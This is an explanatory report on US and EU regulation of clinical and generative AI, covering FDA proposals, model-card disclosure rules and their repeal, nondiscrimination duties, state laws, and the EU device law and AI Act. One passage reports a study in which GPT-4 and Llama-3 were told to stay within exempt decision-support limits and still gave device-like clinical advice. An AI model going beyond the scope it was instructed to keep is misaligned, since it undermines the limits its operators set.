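Generative AI, which includes language models, is harder to fit into this system because its inputs and outputs are so varied. In September 2026, MedTech Dive quoted a government spokesperson as saying that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites the December 2025 clearance of a language-model function from UpDoc as a counterexample. The dispute may be about definitions. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) counts a device as generative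 only if a generative AI model is integral to its output or functionality, and Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a fixed protocol with a conversational interface.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate these devices. It proposes judging their risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm could result if someone relies on a wrong output. The paper sets out four levels of independence: giving information without directing anyone, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone.

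Software that advises on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy would be low-risk, while software that advises on whether chest pain needs emergency care would be high-risk, although both only produce words. Among systems that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would be lower-risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

Companies could not lower their rating through careful wording alone. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output may become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even without words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating either, according to Innolitics. The FDA intends to look at whole conversations, since a chat that starts with general information can end with instructions to the patient.

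For testing, the FDA looked to the way clinicians train and qualify. It calls the approach competency-based. The company would first run the finished product, not just the underlying model, through large sets of standard tests. The FDA proposes ten elements in four groups:

| Group | What the tests would cover |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within the device's scope, admitting uncertainty |
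| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations, communication |
| Generalisability | Consistent answers, and performance across groups of patients |
| Agentic skills | Planning safely, noticing errors in tools, and stopping for human approval before irreversible actions |

The chatbot from an earlier section, which tells patients at home whether their fever is an emergency, could fail by missing sepsis. It could also fail by sending everyone to hospital, because the FDA counts needless escalation as a harm.

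The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It could test the chatbot on past patients' questions, run it during real care without showing anyone its answers, have trained actors play patients, or ask clinicians to judge its answers to real cases. The most demanding option is a prospective study, which the FDA would not require for every device.

An exam is probably a weaker test of a language model than of a doctor, though it is a sensible start. People who can answer hard medical questions can usually answer easy ones too, but a model's failures are less predictable, and the test questions may have been in its training data. Testing the software alone also doesn't show how well patients do when they use it. In the study described in the first section, patients using chatbots did far worse than the chatbots alone. Tests with scripted actors might not reveal this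 problem, because the actors know which symptoms to mention.

Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* reports that the FDA might judge whether many devices are good enough by comparing them with a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. Matching the median clinician may not be enough for a popular device, because it could repeat the same mistake across the country, while a doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients.

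The FDA would let a language model grade the answers if the grader were independent of both the device company and the developer of the model being graded. Independence may not be enough, given the earlier finding that an apparent gain in safety depended on which model did the grading.

### Should monitoring replace some testing?

The paper suggests that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. Companies could repeat the standard tests periodically, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance.

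Innolitics, which sells regulatory and engineering services to device companies, strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of a device on one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Both points are true, but monitoring catches failures only after patients have been exposed to them.

It can also miss rare failures for a long time. Suppose the fever chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 1,000 conversations. If clinicians review 300 conversations chosen at random, the chance that they see even one dangerous answer is

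$$1 - 0.999^{300} \approx 26\%$$

They would need to review about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding a dangerous answer. If the chatbot handled 100,000 conversations a month, about 100 patients a month would get such an answer in the meantime. Targeted checks, such as reviewing every conversation that mentions a stiff neck, would work better, but only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

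The FDA is already trying something similar in a pilot called TEMPO. According to MedTech Dive, participating companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. For devices in general, Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, observes that the FDA has suggested such trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

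Another difficulty is that many devices depend on a general-purpose model from another company, which may update it at any time. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models for device companies to cite in applications. Filing this information would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Developers might see little reason to file, and the FDA asks what would make the scheme useful.

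In the paper, the FDA asks 26 questions about risk, testing before sale, monitoring, general-purpose models and agents. The questions include how large clinical studies should be, whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring, and how device companies should handle a model update they did not choose.

None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and that it does not address whether the agency has the legal authority for these ideas. It also leaves open which software is a device, how the two axes relate to the three device classes, and how much evidence each level of risk would require. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit existing processes, but those for monitoring may need new powers. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years, since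 the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019 and the key guidance followed years later.

### How people responded

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varied advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, health care providers and companies.

Industry broadly likes the two axes but wants clearer rules for using them. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies might otherwise rate similar products differently. It worries that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products around the categories instead of the actual risks. It also opposes turning the axes into a new classification system, and prefers tests of specific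 tasks to broad claims of "competency". Testing specific tasks is a good idea, since a chatbot that handles fevers well may handle chest pain badly.

The Chamber is less convincing when it objects to treating software for patients as riskier by default. It argues that the risk depends on whether adequate safeguards stand between an output and a clinical decision. But a patient at home is often the only safeguard, and a weak one. A higher default risk level seems justified unless the company can show that someone qualified will check the output before the patient acts on it.

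Companies also differ in how much they want guidance. The chief executive of Aidoc, which makes imaging software, told MedTech Dive that guidance specific to generative AI would be helpful but not critical. A lawyer who advises device companies said many were focusing on administrative tools until the FDA clarified its requirements, because nobody wanted to be the "guinea pig".

Commentators outside industry emphasize what happens after a device is sold. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring and told MedTech Dive that current standards are too loose. In Owens's experience, vendors do not always keep their products working well, and it is often unclear whether vendors or hospitals are responsible for noticing a decline.

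Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, wants greater oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. The FDA's proposals would not achieve that, because they apply only to medical devices, and the agency does not currently oversee general-purpose chatbots.

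## Which US rules cover clinical AI that is not regulated as a device?

No single US rule covers clinical AI that the FDA does not review as a device. Federal law bars most providers from discriminating through the tools they use. Some states require providers to tell patients about AI or restrict AI therapy, and much of the rest is voluntary. The federal health department has required suppliers of medical record systems to disclose facts about their predictive tools, but it has repealed that requirement, effective 28 December 2026.

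### What reaches patients without FDA review

Some clinical AI that is not regulated as a device is legally exempt, and some is arguably a device that the FDA has never reviewed. Risk scores supplied with electronic health records can fall into either group. The FDA considers a sepsis alarm a device, yet Epic's sepsis model spread through US hospitals without FDA authorisation. A hospital gets such a score from the company that already supplies its records system, so staff may not think of it as a new product that needs evaluating.

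Device law mainly addresses companies that sell products, and a hospital that builds a model for its own patients isn't selling one. So the sepsis team from the earlier sections could probably start using its model at its own hospital without applying to the FDA, although a company selling the same software would have to apply.

Documentation assistants listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Their makers present them as clerical tools, which usually keeps them outside device law. An assistant that also suggests a diagnosis is harder to describe as clerical. Even one that only drafts notes might leave out a penicillin allergy, and if the doctor signs the note without noticing, the next doctor may prescribe the drug.

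Even appointment software can affect care. The California Department of Justice (2026) describes a model that the University of California, San Francisco used to predict which patients would miss their appointments, so that staff could book a second patient into the same slot. Poorer and marginalised patients were double-booked more often than others.

Device status depends on intended use, so a company that does not market its general chatbot for medicine can stay outside device law no matter how many people ask the chatbot about their symptoms.

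In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) instructed GPT-4 and Llama-3 to stay within the FDA's criteria for exempt decision support, then asked them for help with clinical scenarios involving preventive care or emergencies. Both models still readily gave the kind of advice that would make software a device.

Both models are now old, and newer ones generally follow instructions better. Since the FDA's January 2026 revision, giving a single specific recommendation also counts less against exempting software, but giving emergency advice still counts fully. It is not obvious that a chatbot should withhold such advice, since someone whose friend has collapsed needs to be told immediately to call an ambulance and start chest compressions. The exemption assumes that the user is a professional with time to check the software's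 reasoning, and a bystander usually has neither the training nor the time to do so.

### Making vendors disclose

Before 2025, electronic health record companies decided for themselves how much to tell hospitals about their predictive models. For the audit of 12 Epic models mentioned earlier, Lu and colleagues (2022) drew 220 items from the 15 reporting guidelines. The typical model's documents covered about two-fifths of the items that applied. No single guideline contains all 220 items, so even a careful company would have fallen well short of reporting them all. But a hospital needs the missing facts about external validation and fairness to judge whether a model will work on its own patients.

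The health department's HTI-1 rule came closer than anything else in US law to making a reporting guideline compulsory for companies. The department's health IT office, ONC (2024), issued it as a change to its certification programme for health record software. Certification is voluntary for companies, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. More than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

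From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to make 31 facts about it available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises them:

- who built the tool and who paid for it;
- its intended use, the patients it is for, and its known risks and limits;
- the data it learned from, how the developer validated it and how well it performs;
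- how the developer would maintain and monitor it.

ONC called these facts "source attributes", and most people call a list of them a model card. Companies also had to manage the risks of their tools.

The rule covered a wide range of software. It defined a predictive tool as technology that supports decisions using relationships derived "from training or example data" (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024), so both a sepsis alarm and a readmission score that the FDA would never review needed a model card.

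However, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains, the duty applied to tools that companies supplied as part of certified software. It did not cover the sepsis team's own model or a chatbot on a doctor's phone. It also set no minimum performance. For some items, including external validation, a company could state that the information was unavailable, so a score that nobody had tested at a second hospital could still comply, although the hospital would have known about the gap before switching it on.

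### The repeal

In December 2025, less than a year after the duty took effect, ONC proposed removing it in a rule called HTI-5 (ONC, 2025). The proposal would have cut 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revised seven. The final rule of October 2026 cuts only 14 and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the final rule as significantly scaled back.

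Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that ONC's final rule removes the requirements to provide model cards, manage risk and keep both up to date. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, so the old requirements formally remain until then.

ONC's best argument is that hardly anyone seemed to read the cards. ONC wrote in the proposal, as quoted by the California Department of Justice, that most clinical users lack the time or technical background, and that no public evidence showed "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" using one. Healthcare Dive quotes a related passage in which ONC found no public evidence that the cards had led anyone to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data. The argument is fair and fits the evidence from journals that disclosure achieves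 little when nobody has to act on it.

But the cards had existed for less than a year, and hospitals seldom publish their reasons for rejecting software. ONC may also have looked for the wrong readers. Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments on this part of the proposal opposed removing the cards, and that some pointed out that the main readers are the hospital teams responsible for purchasing, governance and safety. A nurse on a night shift has no reason to open a card, but a purchasing committee can read it once before signing a contract.

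Such a committee might catch problems like the one in the algorithm mentioned earlier, which directed extra care away from Black patients. The algorithm used health care costs as a stand-in for medical need, according to the California Department of Justice. Black patients tend to have less access to care and therefore lower costs, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A buyer who read that the model predicted costs could have asked whether costs were the right thing to predict.

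ONC also argued that the duty was inconsistent because it did not apply to other technology companies working in health care. That is true, but extending the duty to those companies would also have fixed the inconsistency. ONC cited cost as well. Pennic reports estimated savings of $108.1 million a year, which the department values at about $1.55 billion over all future years at a 7% discount rate. These figures cover the entire rule, so they don't show how much the model cards cost anyone.

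The EHR Association (2026), the main trade body for electronic health record vendors, welcomed the final rule in general terms but did not mention the model cards. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that some observers warned the repeal would end the only federal transparency requirement for clinical AI in certified health record systems.

Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital system will probably get them, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may not know what to ask. Under the repeal, each customer also has to request information that a company would otherwise write up once for all of them, so hospitals will bear some of the costs that companies save.

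### What hospitals know about the tools they buy

Since Lu and colleagues, the better evidence on disclosure has come from California, where the attorney general began asking hospitals in 2022 how they deal with racial and ethnic disparities in decision tools. Many said they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally had little insight into how vendors had modelled the data, and said important information was often proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this made the results fairer.

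California used these answers to oppose HTI-5. They show that hospitals lacked information, but they provide little evidence about whether the model cards helped, because the inquiry began more than two years before the cards were required.

California also cites the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents to a 2025 CHAI survey rated AI transparency as important. This is weak evidence of demand for transparency, because people who join such a coalition already care about the subject and can call transparency important without committing to anything. CHAI has also introduced its own model cards at 36 health systems, which is somewhat better evidence of demand but doesn't show how the health systems used them.

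Disclosure is also poor for AI that helps decide what insurers will pay for. WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states, uses AI to help review requests for treatment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain the pilot's records. According to Nonalgorithmic, the records show that Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors in the first three months, over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials, and did not tell the public.

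In Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinician review. The software's designers may have meant it to pass every doubtful request to a person, so the difference does not necessarily mean the software made mistakes. Outsiders would need the vendor's documentation to know whether it was designed that way.

### The duty not to discriminate

In explaining the repeal, ONC left the safety of algorithms to the FDA and to a federal nondiscrimination rule. Of these two, only the nondiscrimination rule covers tools that the FDA does not review. It comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly all hospitals.

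In 2024 the health department added a duty for providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their "patient care decision support tools" use characteristics such as race, sex or age as inputs. Providers must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that using those tools leads to discrimination. McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools* describes the definition of these tools as intentionally broad, covering any automated or non-automated method that supports clinical decisions. Even a paper flowchart for triage counts, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

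| Tool | Model card under HTI-1, until 28 December 2026 | Section 1557 duty on the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score supplied with the record system | Yes | Yes |
| Model that a hospital built for itself | No | Yes |
| Documentation assistant | Only if it comes with the certified record and makes predictions that support decisions | Only if it supports clinical decisions |
| Chatbot that a hospital doctor consults about a patient | Usually not | Probably |
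| Chatbot that a patient uses at home | No | No |

The duty is broad but has gaps. The algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs did not use race as an input, so a hospital that searched only for tools with such inputs would have missed it. The double-booking model might also fall outside the duty, because the department limited the duty to tools for clinical decisions. The general ban on discrimination would still apply in both cases, but someone would first have to notice the problem.

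Providers also depend on vendors for the information they need to identify discriminatory tools. The HTI-1 list included whether a model used characteristics such as race as inputs and how well its training data represented different groups. From 28 December, vendors will no longer have a federal duty to provide this information, though hospitals will still have to look for discriminatory tools. Citing the nondiscrimination rule as a reason to drop these disclosures is odd, because they make the rule easier to follow.

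Providers had to comply with the duty on decision tools by 1 May 2025. Courts have since struck down other parts of the 2024 rule. LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* reports that the department announced in June 2026 that it would not enforce provisions on the definition of sex discrimination that a Mississippi federal court had vacated. Hylant's *Key Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Provisions Permanently Vacated Following Court Rulings* (2026) notes that other requirements remain intact, and these appear to include the duty on decision tools. It is less certain that anyone will enforce that duty. Before the compliance date, the American College of Radiology warned that the department's intentions were unclear because its priorities had changed, it had been reorganised and online guidance had been removed.

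### State laws

States have mostly focused on requiring that patients be told about AI. Under California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person. A message needs no disclaimer if a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. This exemption encourages review, but a hurried doctor may approve a draft without reading it carefully.

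Texas went further in HB 149, which took effect in January 2026. Providers must tell patients when they use AI in a service or treatment, normally no later than the day of the service or treatment. This would cover the sepsis alarm, even though it sends no messages to patients.

Giving patients such notices respects their wish to know, but it probably does little for safety. A patient who learns that the ward uses a sepsis model cannot judge the model or easily move to another hospital. The federal model cards went to institutions that could compare products and reject poor ones. After the repeal, hospitals will have no federal right to know how well an AI product works, although some patients will have a right to be told that the hospital uses AI.

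Some states restrict how companies and therapists may use AI in mental health care. Illinois passed the strictest of the early laws in August 2025. It bars AI from making therapeutic decisions independently or conducting therapy with clients, but lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative and supporting work under certain conditions. Nevada also prohibits companies from offering AI as a provider of mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and it limits advertising and the sale of users' data.

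A ban on AI therapy makes some sense for people in crisis, who may be unable to tell good advice from bad. But it may deprive people of help when no therapist is available. It also works best against products that companies openly sell as therapy, so someone in Illinois can still confide in a general chatbot, which may be less suitable than a purpose-built one. State and federal policy could conflict, since Limbic's AI therapy service is part of the FDA's TEMPO pilot.

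### Voluntary guidance for hospitals

The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. The guidance has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency towards patients, data security, continuing checks on quality, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. It covers tools whether or not the FDA has authorised them, and applies to hospitals, which know how their staff actually use the tools.

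If the sepsis team followed it, someone outside the team would approve the model, monitor its accuracy after launch and receive reports when it fails. The element on safety events may be the most valuable because it encourages hospitals to share reports confidentially, so one hospital could learn from another's missed cases without waiting for a published study.

The guidance is voluntary, and hospitals do not need to follow it to keep their accreditation. The Joint Commission and CHAI announced that they would next release detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification. Certification could reward hospitals that follow the guidance, but those with the weakest oversight are the least likely to apply. The Joint Commission has more leverage through accreditation, which hospitals can use to qualify for Medicare payments. If it added even a few of the seven elements to its accreditation standards,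 most hospitals would have to take them seriously.

### A separate regime for academic hospitals?

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA now at the American Enterprise Institute, proposed in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that Congress create a specific framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he argued that these models should neither face the rules for commercial devices nor go unregulated. Three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

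There is a good case for treating these models differently. The hospital tests its model on the population it treats, can ask its own doctors why they ignore an alarm, and can switch the model off the same day. If hospitals had to file a full FDA application for every local model, and another for each significant change, many would probably stop building them and buy commercial products that fit their patients less well.

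One objection is that the risk to a patient does not depend on who wrote the software. A company that had to obtain authorisation for a sepsis alarm could reasonably complain of unfair competition if a hospital could build a similar one under lighter rules. If a community hospital then copies an academic centre's model, the local testing that justified the lighter rules no longer applies. Congress would have to decide whether sharing a model, with or without payment, turns it into an ordinary device.

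A regime for academic centres would also leave out other hospitals that build or adapt their own tools, often with fewer staff to check them. Expertise does not guarantee good methods. The sepsis team in the earlier example worked at a teaching hospital but still excluded every patient without a lactate test. Whether a special regime would be safer than none depends largely on whether someone independent of the developers has to approve the model.

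## What does European Union law require?

Most clinical AI must pass an independent check under medical device law before it can be sold in the European Union. From 2 August 2028, the AI Act will add duties on training data, record-keeping and human oversight, some of which hospitals will have to meet. Lawmakers are considering a reform that would exempt medical devices from most of these duties, possibly before those duties take effect.

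### How device law classifies software

The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) covers most clinical software, and the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR) covers laboratory tests and the software that interprets them. As in the United States, whether software is a device depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, so neither regulation covers general chatbots. But the MDR's definition of a device explicitly includes prediction and prognosis, and EU law has no equivalent of the US exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check.

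Rule 11 of the MDR sorts software mainly by the harm that a decision based on it could cause.

| Class | Software in this class | Notified body needed? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any medical software not covered below | Usually not |
| IIa | Informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, or monitors bodily processes | Yes |
| IIb | Informs decisions that could cause serious deterioration or surgery, or monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger | Yes |
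| III | Informs decisions that could cause death or irreversible deterioration | Yes |

Very little clinical AI belongs in Class I, because almost any output useful to a doctor informs a decision about diagnosis or treatment. Untreated sepsis can kill, so a strict reading of the rule puts the sepsis model from the earlier sections in Class III. Its developers might argue for Class IIb because the alarm only prompts a doctor to examine the patient, and EU guidance takes into account how directly software determines a decision.

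The IVDR has four classes, from A (lowest risk) to D, and manufacturers need a notified body for nearly everything above Class A. Class C, for example, includes software that helps diagnose cancer from tissue samples. The sepsis model uses both vital signs and blood results, so its developers would first have to work out which regulation applies. Under EU guidance, this depends on which data contribute most to the result.

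A notified body is a private organisation that an EU country has designated to check devices. It audits the manufacturer's quality management system and reviews the technical documentation for every Class III device but only a sample of Class IIa and IIb devices. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, which is a conflict of interest, although national authorities supervise these bodies. The FDA reviews evidence before sale, but in the EU no public agency does this for most software.

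The MDR has a separate route for hospitals that build their own software. A hospital may make and use a device without a notified body if it meets the general safety and performance requirements, has a suitable quality management system, and can justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. It must also publish a declaration about the device and may not pass it on to another organisation. This route resembles the framework Gottlieb proposed for US academic centres, except that it covers all hospitals. Because the hospital largely judges its own work, the problem of independent approval remains.

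### What clinical evaluation demands

Every manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation, which means collecting and assessing the clinical data on a device to see whether it is safe and works as intended. EU guidance divides this into three parts for software. A company selling the sepsis model would have to show that:

1. the model's output has a real association with sepsis, for example because published research links the same vital signs and blood results to it;
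2. the software reliably computes the right output from its inputs, including when data arrive late or in an unexpected format;
3. the output is clinically useful in the patients and setting for which the company sells it.

The IVDR has a similar structure, with scientific validity, analytical performance and clinical performance.

The MDR requires a clinical investigation, a study of the device in people, for most Class III devices. Exceptions include devices equivalent to one already on the market. For lower classes, the manufacturer proposes how much evidence is enough and justifies it to the notified body, and tests on stored records can suffice. The sepsis alarm's classification as Class IIb or Class III could therefore determine whether anyone tests it on a ward before it goes on sale.

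A manufacturer can also rely on clinical data from another company's equivalent device. This is harder than naming a predicate in the United States, because the manufacturer must show technical, biological and clinical equivalence and must have sufficient access to the other device's data, which competitors seldom share. Once the device is on the market, the manufacturer must keep updating its evaluation with experience from actual use.

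### Why most AI devices are high-risk

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers AI in every sector and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that clinical AI falls into this category if it meets two conditions:

- the AI is itself a medical device, or is a safety component of one;
- device law requires a third party to assess that device.

For medical devices, the third party is the notified body, so an AI device in Class IIa or above is high-risk. The label is a weaker guide to danger than it appears, because a tool that sorts skin photographs for a routine appointment and one that directs emergency stroke treatment can both be high-risk, although they fall into different classes under device law.

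Because the second condition depends on device law, a change in device classes would also change which products the AI Act treats as high-risk. If lawmakers stopped requiring a notified body to assess a product, it would normally leave the high-risk category. A model that a hospital builds under the in-house route also appears to fall outside the category, since no notified body has to assess it.

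The Act has a second list of high-risk systems, defined by what they do. It includes software that triages emergency patients and software that helps public bodies decide who is eligible for health services. An emergency triage tool can be on this list and also be a medical device, in which case the Act's requirements may apply to it earlier than to other devices.

### What the duties add to device law

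The Act calls the company that develops a system its "provider" and the hospital that uses it the "deployer". Providers have seven main duties concerning the system itself.

| Duty | What the provider must do | What is new for a device maker |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination |
| Data governance | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for and reduce bias | Nearly all of it |
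| Technical documentation | Describe the system's design, data, training and tests | More detail on the model and its data, in the same file |
| Logging | Make the system record events automatically | Most of it |
| Transparency | Give users the system's accuracy, limits and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups | Mainly the results for particular groups |
| Human oversight | Let users understand, override and stop the system | Guarding against over-reliance on the output |
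| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an appropriate level of each and declare the accuracy | Protection against AI-specific attacks and harmful feedback loops |

The AI Act's data governance requirements add the most to what TRIPOD+AI requires. The sepsis team satisfied TRIPOD+AI just by describing how it had excluded patients without a lactate result. The AI Act would also require the training data to be sufficiently representative of the people the system is intended for, and patients with a lactate result do not represent the whole ward. The company would have to find better data or sell the model only for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis.

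The Act would require the company to examine its data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. But it sets no limit on the gap in the model's sensitivity between the hospital's largest ethnic group and everyone else. Technical standards were meant to make such duties more specific, but they are late. Until they arrive, much depends on what each notified body accepts.

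Hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Logs matter most after something goes wrong. If a patient dies of sepsis and no doctor came, investigators could use the logs to check whether the model had received the latest blood results and whether it raised an alarm. Without logs, they may have only what the busy ward staff remember.

The transparency duty resembles the model card requirement that the United States is about to abolish. Companies must tell the people who use or buy a system about its accuracy, its known limits and the input data it needs. Unlike the US rule, the EU duty comes with a check before sale, so a company can't write that no information about accuracy is available and leave it at that.

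Human oversight is the easiest duty to meet formally without achieving its purpose. A company can add an override button to the software and warn about over-reliance in the instructions, but a tired doctor may still follow the software when it is wrong.

The Act sets no minimum level of accuracy. Device law already requires a product to perform as intended, so the Act adds little here except requirements on attacks, such as tampering with training data, and on feedback loops. A feedback loop could occur if doctors treated everyone the sepsis model flagged, the treatment prevented sepsis in some of them, and the company then retrained the model on records in which those correct warnings looked like false alarms.

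The notified body that checks the device also checks compliance with these duties in the same procedure. The Act also has its own version of the US predetermined change control plan. Changes to a system that keeps learning do not require a new assessment if the provider planned them from the start and the original assessment covered them.

Hospitals also have duties under the AI Act. They must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, monitor the system and tell the provider about risks. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Health Action International, a non-profit group, points out in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that the MDR and IVDR focus on manufacturers and contain no comparable duties for the institutions that use AI. A hospital that switched on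 the sepsis alarm without training anyone to respond would break the AI Act, whereas device law would apply mostly to the manufacturer.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which took effect on 27 July. Medical devices remain in the high-risk regime, but the duties for them now begin on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The duties for systems on the Act's second list, such as those for emergency triage, begin on 2 December 2027. Lawmakers delayed the duties mainly because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready.

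A company that lawfully sells even one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the Act's new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A sepsis alarm launched in June 2028 could therefore stay on the market for years without the Act's checks on its training data. This gives companies a reason to launch just before the deadline and then avoid major improvements, even though the software's accuracy may fall as patients and equipment change.

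To reduce duplication, the Omnibus also lets the Commission limit specific AI Act requirements for devices where device law already gives equal or better protection, provided that overall protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027, and guidelines on combining the two sets of paperwork are due by 1 August 2027. Taylor Wessing stresses that manufacturers must satisfy both laws until the Commission adopts such limits.

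This power covers the provider's duties in the table and several others, but not the article containing the hospital's main duties. That exclusion seems right, because device law has no equivalent duties for hospitals.

The definition of "safety component" has become narrower. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts just because it is part of a medical device. In a hospital scanner, for instance, software that limits the radiation dose would count, but software that suggests the most efficient order of appointments would not. Software that sharpens images is a harder case, because a failure might hide a tumour. The change does not affect the sepsis model or most other standalone software, which is high-risk because it is a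 device in its own right.

Notified bodies already approved to check medical devices can assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, during a transition period of 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties start. After that, a body will need a separate designation under the AI Act to assess AI devices. To speed this up, the Omnibus allows a single application for both designations. If too few bodies apply in time, manufacturers could face a queue when the duties begin.

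Since February 2025, the Act had also required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level. A hospital could probably comply by offering a short course, even if the nurses who attend it do not learn when to distrust an alarm.

### The dispute over Section A and Section B

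Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The high-risk duties apply directly to products under Section A, which currently includes medical devices. Almost none of them apply directly to products under Section B, such as aircraft and cars, because lawmakers are supposed to write similar requirements into the law for each sector instead.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B as part of a wider reform of device law. The European Parliament tried to make the same change sooner through the Omnibus, and adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. The compromise with national governments in May moved only machinery and left devices in Section A. The reform of device law remains open, so devices could still move to Section B.

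Parliament's public health committee voted on that reform on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal but made some changes. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, responded the same day by warning about exemptions from the AI Act, so the committee very likely kept the move to Section B.

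The full Parliament has not voted yet. In June it was aiming to vote in early 2027, according to the Council of the European Union's progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). National governments then have to agree with Parliament on a final text. Several supported a single framework for AI devices in June, although some wanted to change the Commission's powers to set AI requirements within it. For now, devices remain in Section A, and manufacturers have to plan for August 2028 without knowing whether the duties will still apply to them.

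### The case for moving devices

Manufacturers argue that two overlapping laws make them do the same work twice. E-HEALTH-COM (2026) reports that ZVEI, a German manufacturers' association, fully supports the move because device law would then describe the whole assessment, which should prevent contradictions between the two laws. Industry groups also doubt that the Commission's guidelines can settle where one law ends and the other begins. They expect some disputes to reach the EU's highest court and worry that there may be too few notified bodies.

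Only part of the cost of complying with the AI Act comes from duplicated work. Medical device companies already have the quality management system, risk file and technical documentation that device law requires, and the Act lets them add AI-specific risks to their existing systems instead of building new ones. Checking whether the sepsis model's training data represent the ward would be new work for most companies, and it would cost about the same under either law.

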